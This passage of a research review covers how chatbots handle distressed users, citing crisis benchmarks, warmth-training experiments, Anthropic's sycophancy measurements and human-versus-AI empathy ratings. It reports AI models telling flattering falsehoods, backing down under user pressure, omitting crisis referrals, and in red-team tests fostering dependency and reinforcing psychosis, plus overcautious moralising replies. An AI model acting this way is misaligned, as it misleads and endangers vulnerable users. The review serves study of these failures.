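Three language models judged each criterion by majority vote. Their verdicts agreed with individual clinicians' more closely (kappa 0.73) than the clinicians' agreed with each other (0.64). One of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked last at writing replies and met only 20.2% of the criteria for recognising a crisis, so a model can evidently check for a behaviour that it rarely shows unprompted.

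The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria, and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%. The table breaks the scores down by type of behaviour, and the best score in each row can come from a different model.

| Behaviour | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Shows compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognises the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
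| Gives resources the person can act on | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalates | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Gives safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models are good at sounding compassionate and avoiding obvious harm, but weaker at taking steps that might reduce the danger. Several showed compassion in more than 85% of cases but de-escalated in fewer than half. Other researchers found a similar pattern in everyday support, where models comforted people more consistently than they helped with the problem.

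The lowest figure in the table, for disclaimers, is the least worrying. The model that drafted the checklists worked from a fixed list of seven behaviours, so every conversation includes a criterion for disclaimers, even if a clinician would not have thought of one. Anthropic's constitution also treats unnecessary disclaimers as a fault.

Reply length also affects the scores, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. One model, whose median reply was 747 words, scored best on five of the seven behaviours. A statistical adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a reply needs some length to explain how to reach a crisis line. But a benchmark that favours long replies could encourage developers to build models that overwhelm distressed users with text.

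### How often the referral is missing

Rein and colleagues found that in 35.3% of conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one step that the clinicians wanted for connecting the person with help. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest. Every model, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic, missed steps in some of these conversations.

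The researchers examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that chatbots abandon a third of the suicidal users they recognise. In 8% of the conversations, no route offered was adequate to the risk, but more often the guidance was incomplete or too general. For example, a reply might give a national helpline when the clinician also wanted the user to move some pills out of reach.

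The scoring rule makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Judges graded only the last reply in a conversation, and in 21% of the longer conversations in this sample, the model had suggested a way to get help earlier and didn't repeat it. A human supporter might not repeat a phone number in every message. The benchmark also tests models with a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant, so it leaves out product features such as Claude.ai's crisis banner.

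Models may omit a referral because they don't rate replies that include one as better. In a follow-up experiment, researchers showed 22 models their own replies that had failed a criterion beside replies that met it, and asked which was better to send. They then revealed the criterion and asked which reply met it. Cases where models identified the reply that met the criterion but had not preferred it accounted for 85% of the scoring weight the models had lost. When the failed criterion was about providing resources, models explicitly defended leaving them out 39.4% of the time.

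Part of this preference concerned wording. The models preferred the alternative 10.4% of the time when it came from a clinician and 34.0% of the time when it came from another model. The experiment also measured choices between finished replies, which may not explain how a model writes one. Still, most of the models seem able to recognise what the clinicians want, so further training or clearer instructions might change their replies without making the models more capable.

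Whether developers should do that depends on how they weigh two kinds of mistake. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a chatbot will reflexively recommend a therapist to anyone who is sad, while the clinicians worry that it will understand a suicidal person but give them too little to act on. These positions are compatible, since Anthropic wants Claude to direct suicidal users to human support where possible. Satisfying both requires the model to distinguish ordinary sadness from danger and respond differently, but DistressBench found little sign that models do this. Replies barely improved as the need became more urgent, with average scores of 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was already acting.

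Very long conversations may be harder still. The researchers asked trained testers to hold 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, and try to draw out bad behaviour. The testers recorded at least one violation in 18 of the conversations. The most common was sycophantic engagement, in which the chatbot stayed friendly and stopped disagreeing. It occurred in 15 conversations, while emotional dependency and the reinforcement of psychosis occurred in 10 each. Because the testers were trying to provoke failures, these results don't show how often ordinary users encounter them. Larger models may also do better.

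## Does training for warmth make a chatbot less accurate and more agreeable?

Training a chatbot for warmth can make it less accurate and more agreeable, but researchers disagree about how much of the damage comes from the warmth itself. The main evidence is an experiment that Ibrahim and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute published in *Nature* in April 2026. Six months later, researchers at INSAIT, an AI institute at Sofia University, replied that fine-tuning on the same kind of data does similar damage even without a change in tone.

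### The Oxford experiment

The Oxford researchers sampled 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection donated by ChatGPT users. The sample was balanced across six types of conversation, such as factual questions, creative writing, technical help and advice. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy. They then compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals.

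They then fine-tuned five finished chatbots on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. The number before "b" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes.

The test questions came from four sets with checkable answers. The models answered in their own words. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements.

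| Question set | What it tests | Questions | Rise in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Resistance to promoting conspiracy theories | 125 | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 500 | 4.9 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average, so a model that used to make 12 errors in 100 answers would now make about 19.

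Some of the errors sound like friendly reluctance to contradict the user. In an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, someone asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm model might reply that it's "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

### Sad users and mistaken users

Because people who write to a chatbot for comfort rarely send just a trivia question, the researchers added a sentence to each question in which the user expressed an emotion, described their relationship with the chatbot or said how much was at stake. In other versions the user also stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

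| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Any of three emotions | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| Any relationship with the chatbot | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models' loss of accuracy grew by more than half when users expressed sadness, while anger and happiness made no clear difference. This is a problem for emotional support, because these models were meant to comfort sad users.

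When users stated a false belief, warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. In the same analysis, the gap was 6.8 points when users expressed no belief or emotion, so only about 4 of the 11 points come from a greater tendency to agree with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues also report that warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief, a relative increase that looks larger than the same change in percentage points.

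The article's abstract gives a larger increase in error rates, "10 to 30 percentage points", but the article doesn't explain how this range relates to its averages, most of which are below 10 points. Its charts show gaps that large for individual models in particular conditions, especially when users state false beliefs. The range therefore describes the worse cases, and 7 to 12 points is a better estimate of the typical effect.

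### Oxford's four checks

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone, so the researchers looked for other explanations.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on a set of mathematics problems. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. In the four larger models, warmth training didn't cause a general loss of ability, so a developer who ran only these standard tests would have missed the problem.

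Reply length explained little of the effect. The warm models wrote shorter replies (734 characters on average, compared with 877), and shorter replies contained more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.43 points to 6.99.

As the most important check, the researchers also trained "cold" versions of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

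Finally, the researchers put the warmth instructions in a system prompt instead of training the models. Accuracy often fell here too, but by less than with training. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when users stated false beliefs.

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that these tests may overstate the risk if few real messages combine a factual question with a personal disclosure. Commercial developers may also use more sophisticated training. But the researchers also found early signs that warm models affirm users too readily when giving personal advice, and they cite the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew over sycophancy as evidence that the problem occurs in real products.

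### The October 2026 challenge

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, the INSAIT paper, points out that the Oxford experiment did not include a model trained on the same conversations in their original tone. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of the warm rewriting from that of the conversations themselves.

The INSAIT researchers rebuilt the training set on a larger scale, with 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, and made three versions of it. The "no-tone" version kept the original replies. The warm version used the Oxford instructions. The adaptive version matched the tone to the request: direct for facts and code, firm for correcting mistakes, professional for medical, legal and safety questions, and warm for personal troubles. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version.

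The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the three question sets that both teams scored for accuracy. The last column shows how GPT-4o rated the empathy of replies to counselling questions, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 74 | 66 | 59 | 3.47 |
| | No-tone | 65 | 64 | 57 | 3.25 |
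| | Warm | 65 | 60 | 56 | 4.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 82 | 54 | 66 | 3.95 |
| | No-tone | 73 | 49 | 63 | 3.04 |
| | Warm | 76 | 45 | 62 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | None | 73 | 49 | 68 | 3.55 |
| | No-tone | 70 | 35 | 58 | 3.19 |
| | Warm | 71 | 44 | 59 | 4.49 |

Every model lost accuracy on every set after no-tone training. Across the nine comparisons, the warm models scored 0.4 points higher on average than the no-tone models. There were exceptions, such as the extra 4 points that Llama and Qwen3 lost on TriviaQA after warm training. But if the Oxford team had tested only these models, without a no-tone version, it would have blamed warmth for losses that training on the conversations causes anyway.

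The INSAIT researchers attribute most of the loss to distribution shift, a mismatch between a model's training material and the tasks it later performs. ShareGPT consists of long, meandering chats, while the tests mostly consist of single factual or reasoning questions. To check this explanation, they built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. After training for warmth on this set, no model lost more than 3 points on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA.

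That result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The smaller set included practice questions from MedQA and some of the other tests, so training on it partly taught the skills that the researchers later measured. It also lacked a no-tone version.

The same experiment also produced evidence against warmth. One test, MASK, measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, for example when a user demands an article "proving" that the moon landing was a hoax. After warm training on the smaller set, honesty on MASK fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen3 and 13 for DeepSeek. After training on adaptive replies to the same prompts, it fell by 8 points for Llama and 6 for DeepSeek but rose by 20 for Qwen3. Tone therefore seems to matter for honesty even when the training data suits the task. However, MASK has only 125 questions and its scores vary widely, with Qwen3's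 doubling after no-tone training on ShareGPT.

### What each control rules out

| | Oxford's cold control | INSAIT's no-tone control |
|---|---|---|
| Training replies | Rewritten to be curt and neutral | Left unchanged |
| Models | Qwen-32b, Llama-70b, GPT-4o | Three models of about 8 billion parameters |
| Result | Accuracy mostly held up or improved | Accuracy fell about as much as with warm replies |
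| What it rules out | That any fine-tuning on these conversations must reduce accuracy | That a loss after warmth training must come from the warmth |
| What it leaves open | Whether a curt style protects accuracy and hides damage from the data | Whether warmth does extra harm in larger models or in free-form answers |

The two results are compatible because the teams tested mostly different models. Llama-8b is the only model both teams tested, and the Oxford team didn't train a cold version of it. Llama-8b was also the model that lost general knowledge after warmth training, so ordinary fine-tuning damage may well explain much of its decline. That explanation fits GPT-4o less well, since its cold version performed about as well as the original.

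The test formats also differed. The INSAIT researchers used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas the Oxford models wrote free-form answers. A warm style can do little to make an answer vague when the model only has to pick a letter, and the larger Oxford models also did well on multiple-choice questions.

INSAIT's sycophancy test was even less able to detect harm. In it, a model chooses between opinions after the user has stated one. The original Llama model already sided with the user 96% of the time, so there was little room for warmth training to increase that rate. The INSAIT researchers also didn't repeat the Oxford test in which a sad user states a false answer to a factual question.

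Testing warmth with a system prompt avoids the dispute over mismatched training data, because it uses none. When the INSAIT researchers used the Oxford warmth instructions as a system prompt, GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. Llama's score fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 43% to 22% on a test of medical reasoning. Llama's mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long, detailed prompt helped it organise its reasoning. Part of the TriviaQA drop may be an artefact, since the test requires an exact match and can mark a correct but chatty answer as wrong. Even so, instructions to be warm can evidently reduce accuracy in some models and tasks without any fine-tuning.

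Both teams seem to be partly right. Fine-tuning on ill-suited conversations damages small models whatever the tone, and warmth can also do harm by itself. To best separate the two effects, researchers still need to test a no-tone version of a large model such as GPT-4o on free-form answers to sad and mistaken users.

### EMOFACT and reinforcement learning for empathy

The INSAIT team also built a test called EMOFACT, which adds an emotional sentence to questions that have nothing to do with emotion. It has eight versions of each of 1,664 questions from ten datasets. The user is sad, angry, happy or desperate, and the emotional sentence comes before or after the question. In one desperate version, the user says they will lose a scholarship unless they get the right answer within the hour.

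The researchers tested Llama and DeepSeek before fine-tuning and after warm or adaptive training on the smaller, better-matched set. The emotional sentences had mixed effects:

- Honesty on MASK improved in all six cases, by 5 to 24 points.
- Accuracy in medical reasoning fell in five of the six. The original Llama dropped from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering the medical question.
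- Scores on TriviaQA never improved and fell by up to 5 points.

A chatbot can fail an upset user, as Llama did, by responding only to the emotion. For example, it might offer a helpline to someone who needs to know about a drug interaction. Training for warmth reduced this problem, and Llama's medical score then fell by only 4 points when the user was emotional. EMOFACT doesn't test the models from the ShareGPT experiment, so it can't show whether a user's sadness worsens the damage from that training.

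Reinforcement learning gave a less favourable result. Training Qwen2.5-7B with PERM, which rewards replies for showing understanding and concern, raised its empathy rating from 3.59 to 3.92. But its factual recall on TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29%, and its honesty on MASK fell from 26% to 20%. Its mathematics score held steady, and its medical knowledge score rose slightly.

This was a single run with one model, and six points on MASK amount to only seven or eight answers. The researchers also didn't train the model with a reward unrelated to empathy, the kind of control they wanted from the Oxford team, so some of the loss could come from reinforcement learning in general. The result still matters because PERM's reward already includes a judgement of accuracy. The judging model had no reference answers to check against, which may have made that part of the reward too weak to prevent a loss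 of factual recall.

### Anthropic's evidence from Claude

Anthropic has data from commercial models, though without the controls of an academic experiment. In December 2025, it tested whether its models could recover from conversations in which an older Claude model may have been sycophantic. The new model took over partway through, as in the company's recovery test for suicide and self-harm.

| Model | Corrected course |
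|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% |

Haiku is the smallest of the three, so ability doesn't explain the order. Anthropic says it had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. The company sees the scores as reflecting a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. This is plausible, and Anthropic knows how it trained the models, but the three also differ in other ways.

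Anthropic used a broad set of old conversations without selecting those that had gone wrong, and it doesn't report how many needed correcting. Opus 4.5's 10% score therefore doesn't mean that it flattered users in 90% of ordinary conversations. In new simulated conversations, all three models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 seems to have been good at avoiding sycophancy from the start but poor at stopping it once it had appeared in a conversation.

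Anthropic's April 2026 study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance also measured sycophancy. An automated classifier found it in 9% of the roughly 38,000 guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic focused on relationships because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations in total. Claude sometimes agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped a user read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness.

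Anthropic noticed that users push back more often in relationship conversations (21%, against an average of 15% in other areas) and that Claude is more sycophantic when they do (18%, against 9%). But these numbers explain little of the difference. If pushback had the same effect in every area, the expected rate for relationships would be

0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% ≈ 11%

which is far below 25%. Something else about these conversations must matter, and one candidate is that Claude hears only one side of the story.

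### Training against sycophancy in personal advice

Anthropic used these findings to create training material for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It identified the kinds of pushback that tended to make Claude give in, such as criticism of its first assessment or a lot of one-sided detail, and created fictional relationship scenarios that included them. Another copy of Claude then graded the model's replies against Anthropic's constitution.

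To test the result, Anthropic again had the new models take over real conversations, this time ones in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved on other subjects, although the invented scenarios covered only relationships.

One user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. That reply addressed the worry without simply agreeing or disagreeing.

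Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused the improvement. Many things change between one Claude model and the next, and the company has no version of Opus 4.7 with all the other changes but without this data. Claude models also did the grading in both training and measurement, so the measurement may miss some of the same problems that the training missed.

Later results suggest that the tension remains. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, its term for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

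### Why warmth and agreement go together

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect relationships, so the text that models learn from often pairs warm wording with these habits. Training a model to write more warmly may therefore strengthen the habits too. The steering experiments on Claude fit this idea, since adding a "loving" direction to the model's activations made it more sycophantic.

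The second proposed cause is that human raters reward warmth over correctness, and preference training passes this bias on to the model. The evidence for this has weakened. Raters' preference for validating replies is small and often strongest when the user is right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would show after preference training. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

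One of the three tests covers personal advice. The base models' sycophancy score on this test was 41–53%, rising to 75–84% after supervised fine-tuning and 74–88% after preference training. Part of that rise may reflect models learning to be sympathetic, because the test counts emotional validation as sycophancy. Raters may also have influenced the results indirectly if the example replies came from chatbots that preference training had already shaped.

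Different forms of agreeableness may have different origins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Every base model leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and leaned further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable person. The base models mostly kept their own answer when the user merely objected to it, but all the models with later training gave way more often. Models therefore seem to learn deference to a claim from human text, and to learn to back down in conversation from later training. Backing down is the greater danger in a long exchange with someone who is upset.

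Raters can't be the direct cause in the Oxford experiment, because the researchers used only supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o may have softened some corrections when it rewrote the replies, despite its instructions, and a check of 50 messages could have missed this. If so, the models learned from some replies that were slightly evasive as well as warm.

When a language model scores replies, a badly worded scoring guide can directly reward evasion. Claude Opus wrote the guides for Bhattacharjee and colleagues, and its guide for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The effect of a small flaw in a guide can grow as training continues. The gap in wrongful agreement between training for a value and training for its opposite grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 3 points after 1,000.

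A chatbot can become more agreeable without any change in its training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, much as a chatbot's memory feature might. Wrongful agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, though it barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Keeping warmth and accuracy together

Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together. The results would depend largely on how developers combined the two scores, as this example with invented numbers shows.

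| Reply | Warmth | Accuracy | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and false | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| Blunt and true | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Kind and true | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.64 |

Adding the scores for warmth and accuracy ranks a kind and true reply highest, and so does multiplying them. But if the model produces only a warm false reply and a less warm true one, adding the scores rewards the false reply, because its warmth makes up for its inaccuracy, while multiplying them rewards the true one.

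Either method needs a trustworthy accuracy score, which is available for trivia but not for a question like "Was my husband being cruel?" A judge can still assess whether the reply claims more than the evidence supports. For such cases, Li and colleagues propose calling a reply sycophantic only if the user has signalled a belief, preference or self-image, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less sound, for example by leaving a doubtful assumption unexamined. Under this rule, "Of course you're hurt" is acceptable, but "Of course he did it on purpose" is sycophantic if the model has heard only one side. The rule has been tested on only 48 items.

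Ibrahim and colleagues also propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. Existing collections of supportive conversation contain few such examples. Anthropic's relationship scenarios are the closest large-scale attempt, and the results are encouraging, although it hasn't been proven that the scenarios caused them. The INSAIT team's adaptive training also included examples of firm correction, but Llama still sided with the user about 90% of the time afterward, down from 96%.

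System prompts are the easiest remedy to test. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models talk for ten turns with a simulated user who kept pressing for a preferred answer. They scored sycophancy separately from failures of validation, such as ignoring or distorting what the user had shared. For instance, if a team leader is angry that a colleague missed a deadline, a chatbot can be sycophantic by agreeing that the delay was deliberate, or fail to validate by editing the complaint without acknowledging the anger.

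The researchers compared three prompts: an ordinary one, one that put accuracy first, and one that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. The table gives the failure rates of two of the models, as percentages of scenarios.

| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: validation | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4 | 5.5 | 27.4 | 0.9 |
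| Accuracy first | 7.4 | 41.8 | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| Firm and warm | 24.9 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 0.9 or less |

The accuracy prompt greatly reduced sycophancy in all eight models but also made them all colder. The combined prompt, tested on four models, cut sycophancy by about half or more without increasing validation failures. Most of the coldness was avoidable, but some trade-off remained because the accuracy prompt still produced the least sycophancy.

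The researchers tuned the combined prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Because they chose scenarios likely to provoke failure, the percentages don't describe ordinary use. Of the sycophancy they cited, 94% came after the chatbot's first reply, so a test that stops after one message would miss most of it.

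## Do people rate chatbot replies as more compassionate than human ones?

People who read a chatbot's reply and a human's reply to the same message usually rate the chatbot's as more compassionate. Nearly all the evidence comes from ratings by third parties rather than by the people who asked for help. The size of the difference depends a lot on who wrote the human replies and under what conditions.

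### The 2023 comparison with physicians

On the Reddit forum r/AskDocs, volunteers with moderator-verified credentials answer people's medical questions. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) randomly selected 195 questions that physicians had answered there and put them to ChatGPT a few weeks after its release. Three health professionals compared each pair of answers without knowing which was which. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. On a five-point empathy scale, ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.65 and the physicians' answers 2.15.

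One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician wrote, "Sounds like you will be fine," advised flushing the eye and gave the number for poison control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident, explained how to rinse the eye and when to seek help, and said blindness was unlikely. The medical message was much the same, but the physician's reply scored 2.33 for empathy and ChatGPT's scored 4.67.

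The comparison put the physicians, whose answers averaged 52 words to ChatGPT's 211, at a disadvantage. The preference for ChatGPT fell to 62.0% against the longest quarter of the physicians' answers, but that quarter starts at about 62 words, so many of those answers were probably still much shorter than ChatGPT's. The physicians were also unpaid volunteers writing to strangers.

Another weakness is that the raters were co-authors of the paper, not patients, and didn't check the answers separately for accuracy. In one case, about a blow to the head, all three preferred ChatGPT's answer even though they gave the physician's a higher score for quality of information.

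Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, repeated the comparison with 65 of the same questions and 1,454 members of the public. Each participant read one answer and imagined being the patient. ChatGPT averaged 3.25 for empathy and the physicians 2.60. This 0.65-point lead was less than half the 1.5 points that Ayers and colleagues found. In the original study, seeing a short answer beside a long one may have exaggerated the difference.

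Newer models do well on similar questions. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on health questions from Reddit. Raters agreed that Gemini's replies were empathetic in over 90% of ratings. GPT-5 scored below that level, but the forum physicians' replies were rated significantly less empathetic than either model's.

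### Four experiments with better human writers

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) made the comparison more favorable to humans in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. They wrote ten first-person accounts, five of happy experiences and five of painful ones. For the first two experiments, ten people recruited online wrote compassionate replies, and the researchers used only those from the five writers a panel ranked highest. For the last two, five trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the replies. GPT-4 wrote five replies to each account, and the researchers used all of them.

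The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The 556 participants read each account with one human reply and one AI reply, rated both replies for compassion from 1 to 5, and chose the better one. The table shows the AI's lead in compassion points, first for participants who didn't know who had written each reply and then for those who did.

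| Experiment | Human writers | Participants | Average for AI and humans | AI's lead, author hidden | AI's lead, author shown | Effect size for choosing the AI reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected laypeople | 54 | 4.08 and 3.50 | 0.58 | – | 0.68 |
| 2 | Selected laypeople | 197 | 4.06 and 3.60 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Crisis responders | 247 | 4.08 and 3.47 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
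| 4 | Crisis responders | 58 | 3.91 and 3.41 | – | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The effect size is how far the average participant's choices departed from an even split, divided by how much participants varied. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. In the third experiment, participants who weren't told who wrote each reply chose the AI reply 74% of the time on average, compared with 62% for those who were told. Disclosing the author cut the AI's lead in compassion by more than half in both experiments that tested this, but the AI stayed ahead.

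The AI's lead was also larger for painful accounts than for happy ones (0.85 points versus 0.32 in the first experiment). GPT-4 therefore did best, relative to people, on the kind of message a distressed user would send.

To find out why the AI did better, the researchers used the fourth experiment to measure perceived responsiveness, the impression that a reply shows understanding, validation and care. The AI scored higher on all three, with effect sizes of 0.51 for understanding, 0.59 for validation and 1.02 for care. Responsiveness statistically accounted for part of the AI's lead in compassion, but not all of it.

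This explanation is weaker because the two measures overlap. Participants rated care partly by whether the reply expressed empathy or concern, which is close to rating how compassionate it was. The same participants also gave both ratings, so a good overall impression could have raised both scores.

The crisis responders may not have been a tougher comparison than the laypeople. In a direct comparison, raters found the selected laypeople's replies no less compassionate than the responders'. The responders are trained for telephone calls, where they can ask questions and use their voices, but the experiment allowed them only one written message. Each human group also had only five writers, so adding more raters would not show how well the result applies to other writers.

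*ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* reports that readers found ChatGPT's replies more empathetic than those of columnists who were trying to show empathy, and couldn't tell which replies came from the computer.

### What the reviews find

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that used questions or messages from real patients. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the human professionals. The reviewers could combine the results of 13 of the 15 studies, all of which used ChatGPT. In the combined results, ChatGPT's empathy ratings averaged 0.87 standard deviations (a measure of the ratings' spread) higher than the professionals', with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.20.

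If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread, this number gives the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply outscores a randomly chosen human one:

probability = Φ(0.87 ÷ √2) ≈ 0.73

Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A difference of zero would give 0.5, so 0.73 is a clear advantage for the chatbot, but the human reply would still rate higher in about one comparison in four.

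The results behind this average vary widely. The review's I² was 97%, meaning that almost all the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The table shows some of the results, with positive numbers favouring the AI.

| Human writers and task | Standardized mean difference |
|---|---|
| Patient relations officers answering complaints | 2.08 |
| Physicians on r/AskDocs (Ayers and colleagues) | 1.91 |
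| Mental health professionals answering questions on social media | 0.97 |
| Hospital staff answering their own patients' messages | 0.48 |
| Neurologists, rated on a validated ten-question scale | 0.15 |
| Dermatologists answering their own patients | −0.99 |

The last three rows suggest that the advantage shrinks or reverses under more demanding conditions. In only two of the 15 studies did professionals reply to their own patients with access to their records. The AI had a moderate lead in one, and the humans had a large lead in the other. The only study that used a validated empathy questionnaire found the smallest lead for the AI among the studies the reviewers pooled. These studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern justifies caution but doesn't prove that the conditions explain the results.

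Howcroft and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate in nine studies and serious in six. Most studies asked raters a single question, such as how empathetic or friendly the reply was, which each rater could interpret differently. Seven studies used a curated selection of health questions, and several took theirs from public forums, where people may write differently than they would to their own doctor. The raters in every study were observing the exchange rather than taking part in it.

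Raters may recognise a chatbot's replies even when they aren't told who wrote them. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), which compared physicians and a chatbot on questions about medication, three evaluators correctly identified 98.6% to 100% of the chatbot's replies. If raters in other "blind" studies also recognised the chatbot, their attitudes to AI could have raised or lowered the scores they gave.

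Later reviews have similar findings but add less independent evidence than they seem to. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies and found a difference of 1.02, with a confidence interval of 0.44 to 1.60. The review includes the r/AskDocs comparison, which Howcroft and colleagues had already counted, and no randomised trials.

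*A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* covers emotional support as well as medicine, and finds a smaller advantage for AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that all 19 of its effect sizes favoured AI, with an average of 0.54. This average is probably a better estimate for everyday sympathy than the medical figures, since a physician's main task is to answer the medical question.

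### Speech and live conversation

None of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues found compared a chatbot's voice with a professional's. The closest took place at a hospital's outpatient reception in China, where software transcribed patients' speech for a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 and read its answers aloud. Raters scored the chatbot higher for empathy than they scored the reception nurses, with a difference of 0.79. But the raters read transcripts, so they couldn't judge tone of voice. A human supervisor could also block the chatbot's unsafe answers.

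Another study counted expressions of empathy in live text chats about skin problems. Dermatologists used more of them overall than Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2, but the model made more statements of compassion. Nobody had instructed the model to sound empathetic. Both studies are closer to real conversation than studies of replies to forum posts, but answering a few questions at a reception desk is still very different from having a long talk about grief.

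### What in the text earns the ratings

Ruben and colleagues had eleven trained assistants score the answers from r/AskDocs on 13 features, each from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). The assistants did not know that a chatbot had written some of the answers.

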